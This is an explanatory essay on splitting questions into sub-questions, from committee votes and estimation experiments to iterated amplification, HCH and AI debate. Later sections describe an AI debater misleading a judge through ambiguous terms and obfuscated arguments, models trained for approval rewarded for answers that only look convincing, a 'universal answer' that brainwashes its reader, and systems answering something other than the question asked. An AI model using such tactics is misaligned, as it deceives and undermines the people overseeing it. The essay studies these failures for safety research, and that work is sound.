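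Some of its success is luck, however. A committee may rightly reject vans that are expensive but convenient because most members wrongly think they are cheap but inconvenient. If only decisions reached for the right reasons count, votes on the conditions always do at least as well, and in this committee they succeed 61% of the time against 49%. This matters in a tree that stores answers for reuse, because somebody may later look up whether the vans were cheap. Votes on the conditions also record the committee's reasons, so residents can challenge them.

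The independence assumptions are optimistic, since someone who overestimates ridership will probably be wrong about both the cost per rider and the waiting times. Members may also vote tactically. Judith opposes the plan because she believes the vans are cheaper but worse. If she expects Omar and Pat to vote as in the committee's table, she can defeat the plan by voting that the vans are not cheaper, since Omar rejects that condition too. If the committee voted directly on the plan, she would have no reason to misstate her view. Hiding the root question from leaf answerers gives some protection, because people who don't know what a figure is for can't easily tell which way to distort it.

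Bovens and Rabinowicz also found that the same people answering the same questions can reach opposite results depending on the level at which they vote. Suppose the committee considers the service good enough if riders wait no longer or walk less. Judith believes only that they will wait no longer, Omar believes only that they will walk less, and Pat believes neither. If they vote on the two leaf questions, they reject both, so the service fails. If they vote one level higher, on whether the service is good enough, it passes by two to one.

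### Experiments with split estimates

Many leaf answers are numbers, which a formula can combine, whereas paragraphs need someone to merge them, sometimes a paid crowd worker. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested whether people guess a quantity better when they estimate its parts and the results are combined. They put up to five questions to 151 students at the Wharton School. About half of the students estimated each quantity directly, and the others estimated its parts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, and its parts included the population, the size of a family, the share of families with cameras and the share of those cameras that were Polaroids.

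Armstrong and colleagues compared errors across such different quantities by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of 5. Splitting gave a lower median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, and nine of those improvements were statistically significant. Of the other two comparisons, one was a tie and one was slightly worse with splitting. The gains varied widely. In one group, the typical error for film fell from a factor of 21 to 2, but in another it fell only from 10 to 7. Splitting made hardly any difference for the number of families in the country, which most students knew roughly.

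The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. Splitting it into parts reduced the typical error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the estimates were still practically useless. One part, the average number of postcards per participant, is probably as hard to guess as the total. The true total was 66.5 million. According to *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), a misprint turned this into 66.5 billion, and no one objected when later papers repeated the error.

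The experimenters had written the sub-questions themselves, and this seems to matter. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, asked people 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ, and gave each of five groups a different level of help. One group received the parts and a formula for combining them. Another received the parts without the formula. A third listed relevant factors and estimated each, a fourth only listed factors, and the last had no help. Estimates were generally more accurate and closer to each other when the help was more structured. In a side test, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students split two questions themselves. They did worse on both than 11 students who received a ready-made split, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms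 as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to write complete and useful splits to check an estimate, but that a wrong fact in a split can seriously bias the result.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. They went back to the 1988 data and picked six questions that had answers of more than seven digits and had drawn widely differing estimates. The combined direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99, and the split ones by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, the direct estimates were better, typically wrong by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.3 for the split ones.

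They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. It gave these average errors, again as factors:

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
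| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

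Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers, though the gains for shoes and trousers may be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain as about twentyfold, which is too generous because they subtracted one error factor from the other for each question and took the median. Dividing the factors instead gives a gain of about 50 times for car accidents, but only 1.7 and 6.6 times for the two questions in the middle of the range.

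Decomposition made three of the four estimates of small numbers worse, and the estimate of Argentine immigrants was nearly ten times further off. To estimate a group of a few thousand people, participants had to estimate the American population, which is in the hundreds of millions, and they typically missed it by almost a factor of two. They also disagreed as much about each of the parts as about the answer itself.

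Splitting questions did more to prevent enormous errors than to make estimates precise. Over all ten questions, 10.9% of the direct estimates and 9.0% of the split ones were within a tenth of the true value. Both groups were far too confident. They expected to come that close 39% of the time with direct estimates and 33% of the time with split ones. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend considering a split only when people are very unsure and the answer probably has seven or more digits, and dropping it if estimates of the parts vary more than direct estimates of the whole.

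In these experiments, one person worked through all the parts of a question, usually from memory. The results are therefore evidence about splitting a question, but they provide little evidence about what happens when strangers each answer one part. The committee's leaf questions also differ because it can look up what the county pays for its buses rather than relying on memory.

### When errors multiply and when they cancel

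If two factors are each estimated 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. Splitting a quantity into factors therefore works best when some estimates are too high and others too low.

When an answer is the product of k parts, the error in its logarithm is the sum of the errors in the logarithms of the parts. If each of those errors has standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, their sum has standard deviation σ√(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ)). For example, if four parts are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 4 when the errors are independent, about 5.8 when their correlation is 0.2, and 16 when they are perfectly correlated.

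This accounts for much of the pattern in the experiments. An estimate that is off by a factor of 4 is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 90, but worse than a direct guess within a factor of 1.5. There is also a limit to how finely a question should be split, because each factor added to the estimate brings its own error and is worth including only if it makes the others easier to estimate.

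Correlated errors distort products more than sums. If ten neighbourhoods' ridership figures are each 20% too high, their total is also 20% too high. If ten numbers multiplied together are each 20% too high, the product is more than six times the true value. In his review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), MacGregor warns that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors. He recommends combining estimates from several people where possible and trying more than one way of splitting the question.

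Averaging people's numbers, however, can produce a counterpart to the discursive dilemma. Suppose Judith expects 400 van riders a day at $20 each, or $8,000 a day, while Omar expects 1,000 riders at $10 each, or $10,000. If the chair averages their answers to each sub-question, the result is 700 riders at $15, or $10,500, which is more than either of them expects the vans to cost. Geometric means, which multiply two numbers and take the square root, would give about $8,944 whether the chair combines the parts or the totals. But they cause the same problem when the parts of a question are added rather than multiplied, so no single kind of average suits every tree.

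### Forecasts and conditional trees

Forecasters can also split a probability. To judge whether the vans will save money, a forecaster might first consider whether ridership will be high. If high ridership has a 40% chance, and the vans have an 80% chance of saving money with it and a 30% chance without it, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. In two experiments, *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996) compared this method with direct judgments by graduate business students on 32 general-knowledge questions. The conditional method was more accurate and gave more consistent answers when the students took the questionnaire again. It seems to work by evening out random errors and extreme judgments, which is plausible because a weighted average can't be more extreme than the most extreme probability that goes into it.

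A chain of events that must all happen offers no such protection. If a plan has five steps and people give each an 80% chance, multiplying gives 33%. But the steps may well succeed or fail together. A competent van operator who manages the first step might have a 95% chance at each of the others, which would give the plan a 65% chance. The estimate for the fifth step should assume that the first four succeeded, but a leaf answerer who sees only the fifth step doesn't know this and will tend to estimate too low.

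*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional forecasts to find out which questions are worth asking. A conditional tree is a simplified network of forecasting questions, chosen because their answers would change people's forecast for a larger question. The forecasting platform Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes the study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. The larger question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. No one can score forecasts of that for decades, so nearer events that bear on it are valuable. Metaculus opened the larger question and the four most informative indicators to public forecasts. It also asked people to forecast the larger question if each indicator does or doesn't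 happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives an indicator a 20% chance, and the catastrophe a 10% chance if the indicator happens and 1% if it doesn't. Together, these estimates imply an overall probability of 2.8%, so a direct answer of, say, 8% would be inconsistent with them. They also show how informative the indicator is. Learning its outcome would move the forecast from 2.8% to either 10% or 1%, whereas an indicator that left the forecast at 2.8% either way would be useless.

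The indicators are not parts of the root question in the way that cost and service are parts of the committee's decision. The population could collapse without any of them occurring, and all of them could occur without causing harm. Somebody still has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is in each case, which requires considering the whole problem.

Averaging people's answers to each subquestion before combining them can produce a final answer that none of them would give. For example, two forecasters might estimate the chance of a disaster that requires two events. One gives the first event a 90% chance and the second, if the first happens, a 10% chance. The other reverses the numbers. Both put the disaster at 9%, but averaging their answers for each event gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%.

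These two at least agree on which events matter. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide the world up differently, so asking everyone the same conditional questions can miss the source of the disagreement. The essay is referring to a Forecasting Research Institute project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The essay suggests adopting another person's way of splitting the question and filling in one's own probabilities. If the two people still disagree, they can then see which probabilities they disagree on.

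### Values and questions that depend on each other

Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison applies only where the question has a right answer. Whether the vans cost less has one, but whether they serve riders "as well" is only partly a factual question. Judith and Omar may accept the same figures for waits and fares and still disagree about whether being picked up near home makes up for them. A vote on that trade-off can decide what the town does, but it makes no sense to call the voters 70% reliable on a question that has no right answer.

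The chair could try to keep such judgments at the root and leave only facts to the leaves. This is hard because choosing which facts to report already involves judging what matters. An answerer who reports only the average wait leaves out the longest one, which may be what matters to someone with a hospital appointment.

Sub-questions can also depend on each other's answers. Suppose the member estimating the cost assumes 15 vans, and the member estimating the waiting times assumes 30. Both answers may be correct under those assumptions, but the chair would then approve a service with the price of 15 vans and the waiting times of 30. Two people sharing an office would probably notice the mismatch within a minute, but in a tree, whoever writes their questions has to see the connection beforehand and ask for the cost and the waiting time at each fleet size. If fares and operating hours are also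 undecided, and fleet size, fares and hours each have three possible settings, both branches need answers for 27 combinations.

Some subquestions depend on each other. The number of riders affects how long they wait, and the wait affects how many people ride. Neither question can be answered first, so people have to start from a guess, pass answers back and forth, and stop when the answers no longer change much. Each round uses more of the budget, and nobody will ask for a second round unless someone knows that the questions depend on each other.

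## How iterated amplification turns question trees into AI training

A question tree that splits each question into six sub-questions, five levels deep, takes 9,331 calls, and each new question takes as many again. Iterated amplification does the splitting during training instead, so that a single AI model can later answer in one step. Christiano and colleagues tried this on algorithmic puzzles in 2018, and a team at OpenAI used part of the method to summarise novels in 2021.

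### The training loop

Training involves a person and two AI models. The main model learns to answer questions. The other model, the human predictor, learns to split questions and combine answers as the person does. Four processes run side by side:

1. The person receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help. The main model answers it, and the person asks another. After a fixed number of sub-questions, the person writes a final answer, and the system stores the whole exchange.
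2. The predictor trains on these records until it can ask sub-questions and combine the replies much as the person would.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and, with the main model's help, answers a large number of new questions.
4. The main model trains on those questions and their final answers, without the sub-questions.

Amplification means answering a question with the help of several copies of the model, and distillation means training the model to give the resulting answer directly. The predictor saves the person time by learning to imitate them, but the person can't stop after one batch of examples because the main model's replies change as it improves, and the predictor has to learn how the person would react to the new replies.

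At first the main model replies at random, so the person has no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model then learns to answer those. Suppose the chair of the town committee wants to know what the vans cost per rider. A model that has learned to look up yearly costs and yearly ridership can supply both figures, and the chair divides cost by ridership. After enough examples, the model can answer such questions directly, and the chair can use it to help answer the larger question of whether vans are cheaper than buses.

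AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved in a similar way. Searching through possible moves gave better play than the network's first guess, and the network learned to predict what the search would choose. But AlphaZero's wins and losses show whether its search is finding good moves, and iterated amplification has no such score. Its standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the replies. If the chair always forgets to ask about ridership, the model will learn to leave it out too.

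### Why repeated rounds can replace a deeper tree

The four processes run continuously, but their effect is easier to follow as separate rounds. In the first round, the model learns to answer as the person would alone. In the second, the person has helpers who answer like a person alone, so the model learns the answers of a tree with one split. In the third, the helpers already answer like a tree with one split, so the model learns the answers of a tree with two. After six rounds it approximates a tree with five splits, although nobody ever ran one. With six sub-questions per question, each training answer took the work of seven answerers instead of up to 9,331. The method saves work only over many questions, because the model may need thousands of training answers before it has learned anything. Running the tree would take less work for a single decision about buses.

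The approximation depends on accurate distillation, because copying errors compound from round to round. Suppose the person never makes a mistake, each question has two sub-questions, and a wrong answer to either one spoils the final answer. Suppose also that the model miscopies 1% of the answers in every round. After one round it is right 99% of the time. After two rounds it is right 0.99³, or 97%, of the time, because the two helpers that answer the sub-questions and the new copy must all be right. After six rounds the figure is 0.99⁶³, or 53%, the same as for a tree of 63 answerers who each err 1% of the time. If training reduced the copying error to 0.1%, the model would still be right 94% of the time after six rounds.

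Voting would help less in a tree of model copies than in a tree of people, because copies of one model share mistakes. The next round then trains the model on those mistakes as if they were correct.

Distillation also discards the question tree. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to reach its answers differently from the person, perhaps through shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This can make the model much more efficient, but nobody can trace a wrong answer to the leaf where the error began, or supervise steps the model has learned to do internally.

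Training converges when the model's answers match the ones the person gives with the model's help. More than one set of answers can have this property. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Such an answer would be self-consistent. Christiano replied that somebody would have to work to rule out bad solutions like this, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by magic. Starting from questions the person can answer alone should help, since those answers don't depend on the model.

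### Five puzzles with ready-made splits

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. They replaced the person with a hand-written program that split each kind by a fixed rule. The program could query the facts that came with each puzzle, such as the links in a network, and always got correct answers.

| Puzzle | Rule for splitting it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice, and look up one more if the number is odd | 7,000 |
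| What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| How many links separate two points in a network? | Ask for the next point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
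| What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, for example, the program uses one sub-question to find where the item is after six shuffles and a second to find where six more would move an item from that position. It then looks up the effect of the last shuffle.

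For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved the puzzles almost as quickly and needed far less from the expert, though it took about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, more than a team of people could plausibly supply. With amplification, the predictor learned to split questions from at most 24,000 calls to the program, and a team could conceivably demonstrate that many splits.

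The shuffling puzzle results also show how errors passed from one level to the next. The model was always less accurate than the combination of predictor and model that it was imitating. That combination did slightly worse on questions of a given depth than the model did on questions one level shallower. These losses were small enough for training to continue to the longest sequences.

The experiments therefore showed that training can remain stable when a model helps to produce its own training data, which had been a real worry. They left open whether people can split the questions that matter. The program's rules were already a complete, if slow, solution to each puzzle, but nobody has such rules for deciding whether a town should replace its buses. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a predictor may not be able to learn the messy splits that people would make. They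 also chose practice questions that covered every sub-question the program would ask. With a real problem, nobody knows beforehand which sub-questions will come up, and a model is of little help with those it has never practised.

### Summaries of whole novels

OpenAI's alignment team, which Christiano managed with Jan Leike, then applied the idea to a task with no single correct answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The splitting again required no judgment. A program cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until one summary remained. An average book had about 200 passages, and its tree usually had three splits. For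 context, the model also received as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and chose the better of two summaries it had produced. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, which was either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. This saved a great deal of time, because reading a novel took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, together over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

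For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. People's summaries sometimes received these scores too. Wu and colleagues estimate that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

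Some of the mistakes came directly from the splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, the summary of an early chapter can leave out a clue that looks trivial until the last chapter. Summaries can also miss resentment that builds up through many small details, because no single detail is important enough to include. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

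Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, as one would expect if errors accumulate on the way up. Surprisingly, more training near the root didn't help. A model trained only on the opening of each book, with one group of passages and their combined summary, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect that the raters were part of the problem, because they agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. If so, human feedback was least reliable near the root, where the model writes the final summary.

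The project also did not distill the whole task. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so no single model could learn to summarize a novel in one step, and every new book needed its own tree. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so this task no longer requires a tree.

### What became of the idea

A 2024 forum post that received no comments, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, reports the impression that researchers had given up on the method, partly because Ought's work on factored cognition had failed. It points out that Ought wanted sub-problems that someone could finish quickly, which iterated amplification doesn't require, so Ought's failure need not mean that iterated amplification will fail too.

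In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), Shin, Chen and colleagues ran a loop much like the one from 2018, but used the model's own answers even at the leaves. In one experiment, a small model that could add numbers of up to seven digits added short blocks of digits, and a program joined the results into answers for longer numbers. After training on these answers, the model could add numbers of up to 23 digits. A model trained on its own direct answers to the longer sums improved little or not at all.

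The loop failed when the leaf answers were poor. Two models learned to find routes through a single room, one with 79.9% accuracy and the other with 99.4%. After the same twelve rounds on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, the first averaged 19.4% accuracy and the second 80.9%. The loop also failed when the answers were combined wrongly. To add 1160 and 2245, the model might correctly work out that 11 + 22 is 33 and 60 + 45 is 105, but joining these gives 33105 instead of 3405. Shin and colleagues prove that the error rate of the combined answers is at most the share of questions with a wrong part plus the share the combining rule would get wrong even if every part were right. When this total is smaller than the model's error rate from answering the whole question directly, the combined answers are the better training data.

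Combined answers can be useful for training even when many are wrong. One test used questions such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", which splits into who issued it and when he died. In the first round, only 45% of the combined answers from the smallest model and 65% of those from the largest were right, but training on them still made each model better at answering directly. The splits again came with the dataset, and how to find them remains an open problem, as it was in 2018.

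Repeated training can also raise scores without giving a model abilities it lacked. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own verified answers in a small programming language. It improved from round to round, but the original model always overtook it when allowed enough attempts at each problem. That loop didn't split questions, so the result is a warning only about repeated training.

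Iterated amplification works only if a person with helpers does better than the helpers alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on this from 416 people who judged AI behaviour, factual claims and reasoning problems. In one condition, a model split each task, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions the model got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset the model had filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the model split the tasks, whereas in the 2018 proposal the person does. Still, if people adopt their helpers' mistakes, those mistakes carry into the next round of training.

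The large laboratories now emphasise other methods. Jan Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the company spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. He now hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are and can take over the problem. In its work on automated researchers, Anthropic uses a weak model to stand in for people and a strong one to stand in for a future system, and studies how much of the strong model's ability the weak one can bring out. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind concentrates more on getting safety methods into production.

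Researchers still use distillation to train models to give directly the answers that the models first reached through several steps of reasoning. Shin and colleagues also found that brief training on combined answers can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. On five-step puzzles, a model without this preparation never found a correct answer, so it had nothing to learn from. A model with the preparation improved steadily, although only 77% of the answers it had trained on were right.

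### Copying a person or seeking approval

In the 2018 experiments, the model learned to copy the answers of the person and helpers. It could instead learn to find the answer that the person, after consulting helpers, would rate most highly. Christiano's HCH post treats these as separate systems. In the imitation version, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the system. He calls the approval version max-HCH.

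Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm underneath, and Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether they would be as capable. His intuition was that the approval version probably could be and the imitation version probably couldn't. One reason might be that an accurate imitation has to include a person's blind spots. Even if the algorithm could find a pattern in the ridership figures that the chair and the helpers would miss, the imitation version would have to answer as if it hadn't. A system trained for approval could report the pattern, as long as the chair could recognise it as a good answer. But it would also be rewarded for reporting a pattern that only looks convincing.

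Christiano was just as unsure whether either system would stay faithful to the person's judgment. He thought a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. For instance, the chair could refuse any argument longer than a page, but would then miss some good ones. He considered it an open question whether a prudent person can have both capability and faithfulness.

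The book project used both kinds of training, and its results fit his intuition about capability. For summaries of single passages, Wu and colleagues found that 10,000 human-written examples plus 10,000 choices between summaries gave better results than 20,000 human-written examples. Choices were also about three times as fast to collect. But at one point, training on preferences made the model strongly biased toward summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". This habit was harmless and easy to notice, but the habits a more capable model learns when trained for approval may not be.

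### A response need not be an answer

Every answerer in HCH receives a text and sends one back, but the definition doesn't require the reply to answer the question. If Hugh learned that the building was on fire while working out when to have lunch, he would report the fire, and so would a faithful copy of him. The objection is that the answerers in a sufficiently capable tree will nearly always know something more important than the answers to their questions.

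*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* develops this argument for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Suppose the judge asks for 2 + 2. One system replies "4". The other describes a way to make a global catastrophe less likely and argues convincingly that rewarding such information would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences will choose the second reply. The essay's author expects this to start soon after a system becomes better than its users at deciding which question to ask next. A commenter objected that the judge could read both replies and still mark "4" as correct. The author answered that the judge's choice also trains the system, and that a judge might prefer to train it to report fires. The essay leaves open how far the argument applies to HCH and iterated amplification.

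At the leaves of the committee's tree, an answerer has little reason to set the question aside. Someone who sees only "What does the town pay for its buses each year?" and has 15 minutes is unlikely to know anything more urgent. The case is more plausible near the root, where an answerer who has read reports from both branches might reply that the town should first find out whether the operator can hire enough drivers. The chair would probably be glad to have that reply, even though it isn't a yes or a no. Such replies do more harm in the middle of the tree, because an answerer who needs a cost per rider can't do much with advice about drivers. Also, if a well-behaved system sometimes ignores the question, people can no longer treat an ignored question as a sign that something is wrong.

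The kind of training matters too. Training a model to imitate people who always answered the question does little to teach it anything else, although it could still behave differently in situations unlike those in its training. But a model trained for approval is rewarded for giving something other than an answer whenever the rater prefers it. Restricting replies to yes or no would largely prevent this, but would make the system much less useful.

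The early experiments could not have revealed the problem. The puzzles had fixed answer formats, and the raters in the book project chose between two summaries of the same text, neither of which contained anything more valuable than a summary. A direct test would tell raters to choose the better answer, then offer them one reply that answers the question and another with useful but unrelated information. The test would make that information more valuable until raters started choosing it despite their instructions. Training a model on their choices would then show whether it also learns to favor the unrelated information.

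## What theory says about errors that no single step reveals

A question tree can produce a false answer at its root even when everyone in it answers the question they received and gets almost everything right. Sometimes nobody could find the mistake by looking at any one step. Theoretical work on this began with the more optimistic question of what a tree could achieve if nobody in it made a mistake.

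### What a perfect tree could solve

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses complexity theory to compare ways of supervising AI systems. It models the human judge as a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, doubling the length might multiply the work by eight. In exponential time, each extra symbol might double the work, so a question of 300 symbols would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

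A judge who works alone can solve only the problems in a class called P. If the judge can check finished answers, they can also handle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, writing a rota for 200 bus drivers with different days off may be very hard, but anyone can check whether a finished rota works.

Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to question trees in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and soon strengthened three of the results, including the one for weak HCH, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). Together, the results look like this:

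| What the time-limited judge does | Problems the judge can settle in theory |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | Those solvable in polynomial time (P) |
| Checks an answer that an AI system has found | Those with answers that are quick to check (NP) |
| Judges a debate between two AI systems | Those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) |
| Consults a tree whose members exchange short messages (weak HCH) | Those solvable in exponential time (EXP) |
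| Judges a debate in which each side can question earlier copies of the other | Those with a proof that may be exponentially long (NEXP) |
| Consults a tree that uses pointers (strong HCH) | Everything a computer can decide at all (R) |

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a tree might be able to do more. In the proof for weak HCH, the person at the root asks for the state of a computer after its last step. The person who receives this question asks for the state one step earlier and for the symbols nearby, and so on back to the start. The messages stay short even if the computer runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps, because even a step number that large has few digits. But a run of only 100 steps would take at least 10³⁰ answerers. They would ask only about 10,000 different questions, so storing the answers would greatly reduce the number of answerers needed.

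All of these results assume a judge who never gets a small step wrong. Hubinger explicitly assumes that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and that the trained models are as good as possible. Real people are not that reliable. One commenter on the post observed that he can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.

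### One path through the tree

Debate lets a judge settle a large question without reading the whole tree. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

For example, Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can check whether one number is prime but has no time to check a million. So Alice also has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, 41,538 and 36,960, and the judge checks that these add up. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

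A question tree would need a million leaves to count these primes, but here the judge checks only 20 sums and one number. These checks don't prove that the total is right, and they are good evidence only if Bob would have found any mistake. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat it as something to test.

Debate can also need fewer levels than a tree. Suppose the question is which of a million bus timetables is cheapest. In a debate, Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a cheaper one. A tree that compares two timetables at a time needs 20 levels.

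Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge of a debate has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, where each step combines two bits (zeros or ones) into a new one. The other, Bob, names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads its result and its two inputs. Naming one of a million steps takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. They prove that for every problem an efficient debate can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake.

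A judge's mistakes can do more harm in a debate than in a tree, because the debaters choose what the judge looks at. A judge who wrongly believes that 1 is a prime number would get the total wrong by one in an ordinary tree. In a debate, a dishonest Bob could lead this judge to the number 1 and beat an honest Alice. Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes among judges, selecting the better judges, and training them, but they consider it an open question whether people judge well enough.

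"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with a program as the judge. When the program saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Both systems could see the entire digit and try out thousands of continuations before each move. An honest debater with those advantages can usually find evidence against a lie. On harder questions, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

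### A hundred plausible steps and one flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people. Debaters who knew physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew much less. To qualify, judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Some dishonest tactics were familiar. Barnes recalled on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that in a problem about melting icebergs, one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and an air bubble inside it. A rule called cross-examination dealt with this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, so the copy's answer can't depend on which meaning turns out to be convenient later. For human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can take the copy's place.

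Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has many plausible steps, and at least one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. A debater can build one using formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first claim is wrong, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, only the second is wrong. So exactly one claim is wrong, and even the debater who made them doesn't know which. The debater can then split both claims in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which exactly one is wrong, and each has less than a 1% chance of being that one.

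Informally, the debater looks for a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false claims to build on.

A van company might give the town committee a 100-step argument that vans would cost less than buses. A transport expert who has seen many such schemes could be sure that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, but have no idea which. The expert should then be 99% confident in each step, yet certain that the argument fails.

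This is consistent, because the chance that each step is right doesn't determine the chance that they all are. If the errors were independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the steps could only fail together, perhaps because they all used the same ridership survey, it would be 99%. In the company's argument it is zero. Someone who sees one step at a time can't tell these cases apart.

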